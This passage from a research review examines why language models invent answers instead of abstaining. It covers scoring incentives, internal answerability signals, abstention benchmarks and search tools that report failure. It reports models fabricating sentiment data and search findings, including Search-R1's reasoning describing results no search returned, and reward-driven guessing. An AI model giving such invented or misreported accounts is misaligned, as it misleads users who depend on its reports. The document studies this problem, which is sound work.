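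The evidence from the other models is weaker. Sonnet and most of the open models nearly always invented a reaction in prose too, so the form can't have been the main cause. Giving the open models a way to decline didn't help most of them either. In a further test, Usman used software that restricted five open models to valid entries, which included "insufficient evidence" and a blank. In 40 trials each, none used those options for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two did occasionally use "insufficient evidence" for a less important field, on how controversial the post was.

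A second test used 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood on all 20 tickets, in one case inferring frustration from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field, whereas the mood field only accepted moods from a list. The three Claude models, including Sonnet, which had invented most of the social media reactions, invented nothing on these tickets in any format. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly.

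Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment. In prose, a similar instruction had cut invention from 39% to 4%, but with required fields it made no difference to four of the six models, in ten trials each. Usman attributes this to developers training models to treat a format as compulsory and abstention as optional. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not vary the models' training, and a person facing a required field with no suitable option might well choose one too. Whatever the explanation, form designers should include an option for missing evidence in every required list and check that their chosen model uses it.

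### Beyond missing facts

The argument works best for a question like Kalai's birthday, which has one right answer that the model doesn't know, but many of the unanswerable questions people ask are not of this kind.

The proof that guessing always scores better than abstaining assumes that some response other than abstaining would earn the point. It therefore gives no reason to invent a date when someone asks when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, because no date would earn the point. If the grader gives the point for correcting the mistake, a model that spots the mistake should correct it. If the grader counts a correction as an abstention, no response can earn the point, and inventing a date scores no better than correcting the user.

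Even if a grader gives full credit for correcting a false premise, a model that is unsure whether the premise is false may still score better by answering. Suppose it assigns a 30% probability to the premise being false and, if the premise is true, a 60% probability to its answer being right. Answering then has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of earning the point, while a correction has a 30% chance. On a test where nearly every premise is sound, the model would learn to accept them all. Penalties for wrong responses don't solve this. With a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, neither response is likely enough to be right, so the model should say "I don't know", which leaves the user's belief in the premise unchanged.

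Kalai and colleagues do not discuss false premises as a category. Their closest example is the trick question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They attribute errors on it to how much it differs from the questions in the training data, a cause unrelated to rewards for guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that its mathematical result does not cover unclear questions. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a response about mobile phones is a mistake, but it falls outside the paper's definition of an error because nothing in the question or the response reveals it. The argument about tests still partly applies. The paper notes that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for requesting clarification, so a model that picks the most likely reading will outscore one that checks with the user.

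Kalai and colleagues sort answers into three categories: right, wrong and "I don't know". They acknowledge that these are incomplete, since a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. The question about the dog's dose falls between the categories because a model can be certain of the dosing rule and have no idea of the dog's weight. Its confidence in any single figure is low, so a penalty for wrong answers would correctly stop it from answering "50 mg", but a bare "I don't know" would then score as well as a helpful partial answer.

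For open-ended requests such as biographies, they suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say it would also be natural to consider degrees of error. Counting a whole response as wrong for one falsehood would discourage long answers even when nearly every claim is true, so it is more sensible to penalize each false claim separately. Liu and Wang's reward for true claims is this per-claim rule with a threshold of 60%.

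Even then, a model scores the same whether it drops a doubtful claim without saying so or tells the reader what is missing. A resident who asked about the bridge would learn more from "the documents don't mention a toll" than from a report that leaves tolls out. A scoring rule for long answers would have to give credit for that sentence when it is true and useful, and Kalai and colleagues do not propose one.

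### Critics who blame the model's design

Some researchers reject the idea that better incentives could solve the problem. Mohsin and colleagues offer proofs that hallucination is inevitable. In one, they take any list of models that a computer could generate and construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's output on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the fact that no model can correctly predict, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

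OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, disagrees that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two sides use different definitions. In Mohsin and colleagues' proof about computer programs, the model must answer yes or no and cannot say "I don't know". They show that no model can answer everything correctly, which OpenAI also accepts. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system would not be very useful, so the practical question is how many good answers a model must give up to avoid bad ones.

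Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attack this view more directly. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, only continues patterns of text. By their account, it must always produce a next word, has no mechanism for abstaining and has no representation of what it does and does not know. They conclude that rewards can change the style of a model's answers but can't teach it when to abstain. Their main evidence is the Licensing Oracle, a program they built that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

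The success of an outside checker does not show that other methods can't work, and a model that must produce words can produce "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that this would be just another learned pattern. But for incentives to work, the model only has to say it more often when it would otherwise be wrong, as GPT-5-mini did. On SimpleQA, the model was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it attempted nearly all the rest, and the change in its scores implies that it got only about 9% of those right.

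## The view that models register unanswerability but do not act on it

Researchers who have studied the internal activity of language models find that it differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, even when the model answers both. They mostly disagree with Ackermann and Emanuilov, who hold that a model has no representation of what it does and does not know. Some conclude that the model has the information it would need to abstain, but that this information does not determine its response. If they are right, developers could reduce invented answers without teaching models any new facts.

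### A signal behind the invented answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these as input. By the time the model starts to respond, its activations reflect the question and the context together.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) compared the responses of three open models with their activations. The models had 11 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and each question came with text that might or might not answer it. Google's Flan-UL2 rarely abstained on unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, with an F1 of 13.8 for abstaining. A simple classifier, trained on 800 other examples and given only the model's activations as it began to respond, scored 87.3 on the same test. A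 classifier that used the model's input layer, where the words have not yet influenced one another, scored only 42.2.

The researchers then told the models what to reply if a question was unanswerable, and Flan-UL2's F1 rose from 13.8 to 83.9. The instruction contained no information about the text, so the model could already tell most of the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. The instruction also lowered the models' average F1 on answerable questions by 8.3%.

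A classifier can find a pattern in a model's activations that the model does not use. To test whether Flan-UL2 used the pattern, Slobodkin and colleagues altered its activations so that no classifier of this simple kind could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 for abstaining on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The pattern had therefore been influencing the model's responses, though evidently not enough to make it abstain reliably.

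### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one way a model can fail to decline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, a pathway that leads to the reply "I don't have enough information" is on by default. Familiar people and things activate a "known answer" pattern that switches this pathway off. The model therefore answers when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" pattern for the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

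The same thing can happen without any interference when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. This could explain why a model might decline to discuss a stranger but invent details about someone slightly famous.

The finding supports the control view only in part, because the pathway responds to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the fact the user wants. In these cases the pathway works but relies on the wrong signal. It also would not help with the dog owner's question, which contains no unfamiliar name. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts.

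### A direction for "unanswerable"

A list of activations can be treated as a point in space. In Qwen3-4B, each list has 2,560 numbers, so the space has 2,560 dimensions. If unanswerable questions tend to lie to one side of answerable ones, a straight line from the average answerable point to the average unanswerable point gives a direction. Researchers can score a new question by how far along that direction it lies:

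direction = average activations for unanswerable questions − average activations for answerable questions

score = activations for the new question · direction scaled to length 1

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the average list was (2, 5) for unanswerable questions and (2, 1) for answerable ones. The difference is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. A new question at (3, 4) scores 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. If the threshold were 3, this question would count as unanswerable.

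In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four collections of questions with passages. They calculated a candidate direction for each layer and for several positions just after the question. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most raised the probability of a reply starting with the first token of "unanswerable". The best directions came from layers near the middle of the model.

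On the collection it came from, the direction had an average F1 of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 86.5% and 87.8% for a trained classifier. On other collections, the classifier's recall fell by 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%, apparently because the classifier had learned more of the quirks of its training questions. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's errors and judged the label wrong in 26.

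They then used the direction to steer the models, by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. These are the average abstention rates at the strongest settings:

| Change to the activations | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Steering this strongly controls whether the model abstains but barely improves its choice of when to abstain, because adding the direction makes the model decline nearly every question.

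*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* suggests a reason. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. They used pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible, such as a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question specifying "the 2006 film". In Qwen3-4B, steering along one direction also changed how often the model abstained on the other two types of prompt. Part of the signal therefore seems to be a general readiness to decline, which also applies to harmful requests. A high score may show only that the model is close to declining, not that it has detected what is missing.

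### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

The signal is easy to read but often fails to change the response. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, using 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, KUQ and MuSiQue. KUQ contains questions about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which may be missing.

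Before writing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that often open an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and counted all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin for each question:

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

If "The" scores 12 and "Unclear" scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. A negative margin means it leans towards abstaining.

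The margin had a mean AUROC of 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. On average, then, a randomly chosen answerable question would have a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time.

A model can give answerable questions higher margins than unanswerable ones and still answer too many questions. If every unanswerable question had a margin of 1 and every answerable one a margin of 5, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the model would answer everything because all the margins are above zero. In the results, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin above zero, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

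The models also leaned towards abstaining on an average of 29% of the answerable questions. They made both kinds of error about equally often, so as a group they were not biased towards answering.

#### Finding the parts that matter

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a sublayer that processes each token's activations separately. Each head and sublayer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates its final scores. Researchers can therefore divide the margin into a contribution from each head and sublayer.

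Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 promising parts of each model and gave each one a gate, a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They left the rest of the model unchanged and set the gates in three stages:

1. A program adjusts the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, it continues under pressure to turn every gate on. The researchers call parts that stay off "abstention-promoting".
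3. Starting again from the settings in stage 1, it continues under pressure to turn every gate off. They call parts that stay on "commitment-promoting".

Parts that just follow the pressure are irrelevant to the decision. The researchers kept only the parts that had the same role in at least eight of ten runs and named them the Commit-Abstain Circuit. These made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's parts, with a median of 5.2%.

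The timing fits the control view. On unanswerable questions, the margin rose through about the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling. The parts of the model that promote commitment also tended to come earlier. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model builds up a push to answer and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

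The names of the two groups are less convincing. A part is labelled "abstention-promoting" if it raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so it may push towards answering on both. Removing these parts mostly had the expected effect, changing 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Removing the "commitment-promoting" parts should have made the models abstain more, but it changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also reduced the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 for randomly chosen parts. The "commitment-promoting" parts seem to matter more for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions than for making the models answer.

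Strengthening the late correction did not solve the problem either. When the researchers multiplied the output of the parts of the models that promote abstention by up to three, the rate at which the models answered unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

#### A small added rule

A better approach was to replace the model's decision. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the separate contributions of the circuit's parts, where the model's own margin uses only their total. These are the average results on questions kept out of the training:

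| Result | Model's own margin | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to answer or abstain | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions on which it abstained | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions it answered | 29.6% | about 25% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its column, because half the questions were unanswerable. About four fifths of the 12.2-point gain came from fewer needless abstentions. The rule is useful, but it prevented only about one in six of the unsupported answers that the study set out to explain.

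The gain suggests that the circuit contains information that is lost in the model's own decision. A network of the same kind, given randomly chosen parts, was correct only 69.4% of the time, no better than the model's own margin. The rule also raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two held-out datasets.

Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the questions. The rule raised accuracy from 70.7% to 92.3% on KUQ, but only from 66.5% to 74.5% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 70.4% to 77.4% on MuSiQue. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models on SelfAware, which also includes questions without definite answers. Classifiers that used the models' activations had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but one given only a list of the words in each question still reached 0.87. Questions about the meaning of life are worded differently from trivia questions, and KUQ's unanswerable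 and answerable questions may differ in a similar way.

### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Researchers can interrupt a reasoning model partway through its written working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five open reasoning models competition maths problems with a flaw, such as a missing condition. One problem asked for the value of an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The instructions told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked the necessary information.

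Even so, they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Some responses invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after stating that the problem might lack information.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at points where the model had written a paragraph break or the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The model correctly abstained at one of these points in more than half of the cases where it had gone in circles, and in a notable share of those where it had ended up inventing an answer. Classifiers applied to the models' activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end.

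"Err knowingly" is still too strong. A model that is stopped many times has many chances to abstain, so it could abstain by luck. To guard against this, the researchers asked for an explanation of why the problem was unanswerable, but that request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. They also found that the models had less confidence in "I don't know" during failed attempts than during successful ones. The failures therefore look more like cases where the model only weakly recognized that the problem was unanswerable than cases where it fully recognized this and answered anyway.

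Weak recognition can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues monitored each model's activations and steered it towards abstaining at the right moment, the abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

### When there is nothing to act on

Kirichenko and colleagues, who built AbstentionBench, think the problem is deeper and that models cannot reason about uncertainty. A classifier that separates answerable from unanswerable questions using a model's activations does not refute this view. The activations for a dosing question that omits the patient's weight may differ from those for a complete question, even if the model cannot work out that the dose depends on weight.

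Some errors may produce no internal signal. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. It would produce this error in much the same way as it recalls a true fact.

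The test blocked the flow of information from the person or thing in the question to the point where the model answers. A wrong answer counted as based on a learned association if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. For Llama 3 8B, methods that read the model's internal signals had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these association errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Training the model to refuse worked on 33% of the association errors and 82% of the others.

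Association errors made up 1% of responses about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. They are therefore more common on the subjects where Anthropic's known-name pathway would switch off the default reply.

The answerability signal also fails to detect when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. Wagner found that the average answerability score was 0.90 for questions Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. If the model were asked for Kalai's birthday, the signal would probably mark the question as answerable, because birthdays are the kind of thing people know. The model's confidence in its own wording better predicted which answers were wrong.

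#### False premises

A model cannot register that a premise is false if it has no information that contradicts the premise, so the control view can apply only when the model has the relevant fact and does not use it.

Models sometimes register that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B, a small open model, corrected falsehoods when asked about them but accepted them when a question was worded as if they were true. The model gave wrong answers to 29 of 125 misleading prompts. On 25 prompts, the true answer was among the strongest candidates inside the model but did not appear in its response.

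For real long-form questions, the evidence is weaker. Wagner tested five models on 1,000 Reddit questions from CREPE, half of them with a false premise. These are the AUROCs for telling the two halves apart:

| Source of the signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Which words the question contains | 0.59 |
| Asking the model directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
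| The model's activations | 0.69–0.78 |

The activations contain more information than the model's replies, which favours the control view. But even at 0.78, the signal would put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. The direction that Lavi and colleagues derived from passages also worked less well here, with F1 scores of 59% to 62% on CREPE and 71% to 79% on SelfAware.

The modest signal had some practical value. When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged sound ones as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when the activations suggested a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

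The two readings explain different failures. Control is a good explanation when a passage lacks the answer, since adding a single instruction can produce most of the abstentions. It explains only some of the failures on questions with false premises, and little about confident errors on familiar subjects, where the model's activations barely indicate the error.

### From the first token to a long answer

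The margin in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* depends on the first token of the response. Nguyen and colleagues found that it agreed with full responses of up to 256 tokens 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions began as an answer and then changed course, as good long answers to unanswerable questions often do.

The best reply to the dog's owner might begin "Multiply your dog's weight by five", which counts as answering, as does the invented "50 mg". The hedged guess "I can't be certain, but probably 50 mg" counts as abstaining because it begins with "I".

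Two of the study's examples show the same difficulty. One question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It was labelled "unanswerable", and Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could help. The reply was too confident, but a good paragraph could have described the evidence so far and what remains uncertain.

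The other example asked which party had many of its key figures returned to the Scottish Parliament, but the passage said that many of Labour's were *not* returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as an unsupported answer, but it comes close to correcting the question.

An experiment to decide between the readings would have to follow the signal through a long answer. It could use questions with several parts, such as the resident's request about the bridge, and proceed as follows:

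1. Researchers prepare two versions of the council documents that differ in one sentence, which gives the toll. They do the same for many other questions, including some with true and false premises.
2. In a separate conversation, they ask the model directly whether the documents give the toll or whether the premise is true. This identifies the gaps and mistakes that the model can detect when prompted.
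3. They ask for the full report and measure the unanswerability signal just before each claim, using a direction calculated from unrelated questions.
4. They steer the model slightly towards abstaining just before the claims with the highest scores. For comparison, they apply the same push before randomly chosen claims and also try a random direction of the same strength.
5. Graders who do not know which version they are reading mark each claim as supported or invented, and note whether the report admits what is missing.

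If the model registers that information is missing but fails to act on it, the signal should rise before the model invents a toll, at least for gaps it could detect when asked. A push at that point should replace the invented figure with a statement that the documents do not give one, without changing the cost or the starting date. If the model cannot reason about what is missing, the signal should be about the same before invented and supported claims, and the push should remove both at similar rates.

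Questions on which the model fails step 2 need separate analysis, because neither reading predicts a signal there. Otherwise, a model that lacks the facts could look like one that has them but does not use them.

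## Whether larger models, reasoning and search have removed the problem

Many of the models in the studies so far are small or out of date. Developers have since built larger ones, trained them to reason before answering and connected them to search tools. Any of these changes might reduce invented answers even if nobody worked on abstention directly. A larger model stores more facts, reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a gap in them, and search can supply facts the model lacks.

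### AbstentionBench and the effect of size

The broadest test of this idea is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025. They reviewed 82 existing collections of questions and kept 17 in which abstaining was sometimes the right response. They made three more from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How much did she spend in total?" The 20 collections contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to test whether models abstain needlessly.

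The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained. Its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models is less certain.

The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, called recall, varied widely with the kind of question. It was nearly perfect on one collection of questions that nobody can answer, and close to zero on MediQ, which contains medical questions with missing patient details. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

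More capable models were not consistently better at abstaining. On maths problems with missing information, models that were better at the complete problems abstained more often, but on questions about events after a model's training, the more accurate models abstained less. This may be because a model that has usually been right has few signs that its information is out of date.

All these models are now old, and several of the companies have replaced theirs more than once, so AbstentionBench can't show how often a current model abstains. It is still useful for comparing models that differ in only one respect, such as size or a stage of training.

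### Whether reasoning helps

To see where abstention comes from, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training:

| Stage of training | What the model learns from | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good responses | Improved for most kinds of question, but fell sharply when the context lacked a detail |
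| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | Improved for most kinds of question |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Maths and other tasks that a program can mark | Fell |

They suggest that the fall in the first row happened because the training examples included few questions with missing context. One would expect the fall in the last row if a program gives points for right answers and none for noticing that a problem has no answer.

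Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on. Both had learned to reason only by imitating written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one collection of flawed maths problems and got worse on another. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers.

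Later results are more mixed. In the *Minecraft* study, reasoning made most models worse at admitting ignorance when they had no search tool. However, in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more on short questions when it reasoned first, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Reasoning for longer may make little difference. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high nearly tripled the cost of each correct response, while abstention barely changed, falling from 46.6% to 45.4%.

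The 24% drop is therefore better treated as a finding about two reasoning models from early 2025 than as a general effect of reasoning. The GPT-5.2 result shows that a reasoning model can abstain more, but OpenAI has not published enough about the model's training to explain why.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model sees before the user's question, describing when it should not give a definite answer. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much increase in needless abstention, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. *Over-Searching* reports that a similar instruction raised average abstention in six models from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%.

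### Short factual questions

The clearest evidence of progress comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of what models know, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Every question has one short answer, such as a name or a number, and the models have no search tool. The researchers instruct the models to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

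A judge model sorts the answers into four groups: right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partly right, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. Jackson and colleagues then calculate two figures:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

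net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. In the net score, a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains and abstaining leaves the score unchanged, so by the threshold argument a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The best score a year later was far higher. The figures marked "about" below follow from the published ones:

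| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), November 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum reasoning), version 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. The two net scores are therefore not on the same scale, but the harder test makes the rise from 4.8 to 67 more impressive. Memorization probably doesn't explain the rise, because 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones.

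Dropping easy questions should affect the hallucination rate less, because the rate ignores questions that a model gets right. By that measure, the best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, has not improved on Claude Opus 4.1. It gives far fewer wrong answers, but mainly because it knows more. When it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The questions it misses are presumably harder than those Opus 4.1 missed, so the two rates do not prove that it is worse at recognizing its limits.

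Other models have become much better at declining to answer when they don't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of about 4%, the lowest on the current list, but declining more often must have left it with fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, this means Carbon answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly.

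Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43 for the same answers. Carbon would beat that even if it got only half the questions right. It would give wrong answers to 4% of the other half, or two in every 100 questions, and score 50 − 6 = 44. A student checking facts for a quiz might prefer Fable 5.2, while a pharmacist might prefer Carbon.

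A low rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, the third lowest on the list. Suppose a model of this kind answers 4 questions in 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines the other 88. Its hallucination rate is about 8%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 96 questions it did not answer correctly. But its net score is −4, and it is almost useless as a source of facts. The rate is informative only alongside the share of questions the model answers correctly.

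Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's overall index of model intelligence. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues recommended.

The test covers only one sense of "unanswerable", though. Jackson and colleagues removed or rewrote ambiguous questions, and every question has a known answer. A model can therefore score well without ever detecting a false premise or a missing detail, such as a dog's weight.

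*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) tested models with 204 questions about figures that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence on every question, GPT-5.5 on 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8, another strong model, did so on only 81.4%. Looking for one named figure is simpler than writing a report and noticing along the way that the documents don't mention a toll.

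### A search tool that admits failure

Search should help most when a model lacks a fact, but a typical search tool returns its closest matches even if none contains the answer, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens when the tool reports the failure.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full index and once after the researchers had removed the articles that contained the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. In the second condition, the search tool returned either irrelevant passages or a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

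For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the message raised average abstention on the unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Across all the models with the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from the irrelevant passages, so those passages had evidently been part of the problem.

What the tool returned also affected how often these three models abstained. They abstained 79.5% of the time when it returned only a code for "no result", and 92.5% when it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". When it instead returned the irrelevant passages with a warning that they might not be relevant, the models abstained only 29.2% of the time. The passages seem to have influenced the models' answers despite the warning.

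The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, barely reacted. Their abstention rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the system prompt, telling them to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer, worked better. These are the averages for the two models on the unanswerable questions:

| Outcome | Ordinary search | Tool reports failure | Instruction in the system prompt |
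|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1.4% | 3.2% | 17.3% |
| Right answer from memory | 36.6% | 39.0% | 27.0% |
| Wrong or hedged answer | 46.3% | 43.4% | 41.2% |
| No final answer | about 16% | about 14% | about 15% |

These models were often right when they answered despite the failed search. They had learned many of the facts in training, and a gap in the search index was no reason to disregard them. The basic instructions did not clearly rule out answering from memory.

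But by the study's scoring, they were wrong at least as often as they were right. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted wordings and counted anything else as wrong. Even with the full index, where the evidence was available, the program accepted only 54% of the two models' answers. Some of the 43.4% were therefore probably correct answers in different words, which makes that figure an upper limit.

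Compared with ordinary search, the system prompt reduced right answers by 9.6 percentage points and wrong answers by only 5.1 points. That trade-off would suit the admissions office, but not someone who wants to know when a DVD came out. The models also did not appear to withhold mainly the answers most likely to be wrong.

It is less clear why the same advice worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's message, where it raised abstention only to about 6%. Perhaps developers train models to be wary of instructions in search results, since anyone can publish a web page, but Chandradevan and colleagues did not test this.

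Another model, Search-R1, abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions, whether or not the search tool reported failure. Its developers had trained it to search by rewarding only answers that exactly matched the correct one, so "unknown" earned nothing. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly after a refusal from the tool, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. These results are consistent with the view that rewards encourage guessing, but results from one model can't establish the cause.

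The large gains for the other three models also depend on a search tool that always detects when it has failed. The researchers could provide one because they had removed the answers themselves, but a real tool can only estimate whether a search has failed. The most cautious detector they tried used a language model to check whether each passage could support an answer. With Qwen3-8B, this detector refused at least once on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% to 34% of the answerable ones. Abstention rose to between 54% and 57%, compared with more than 90% with the perfect detector.

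### Searching for answers that do not exist

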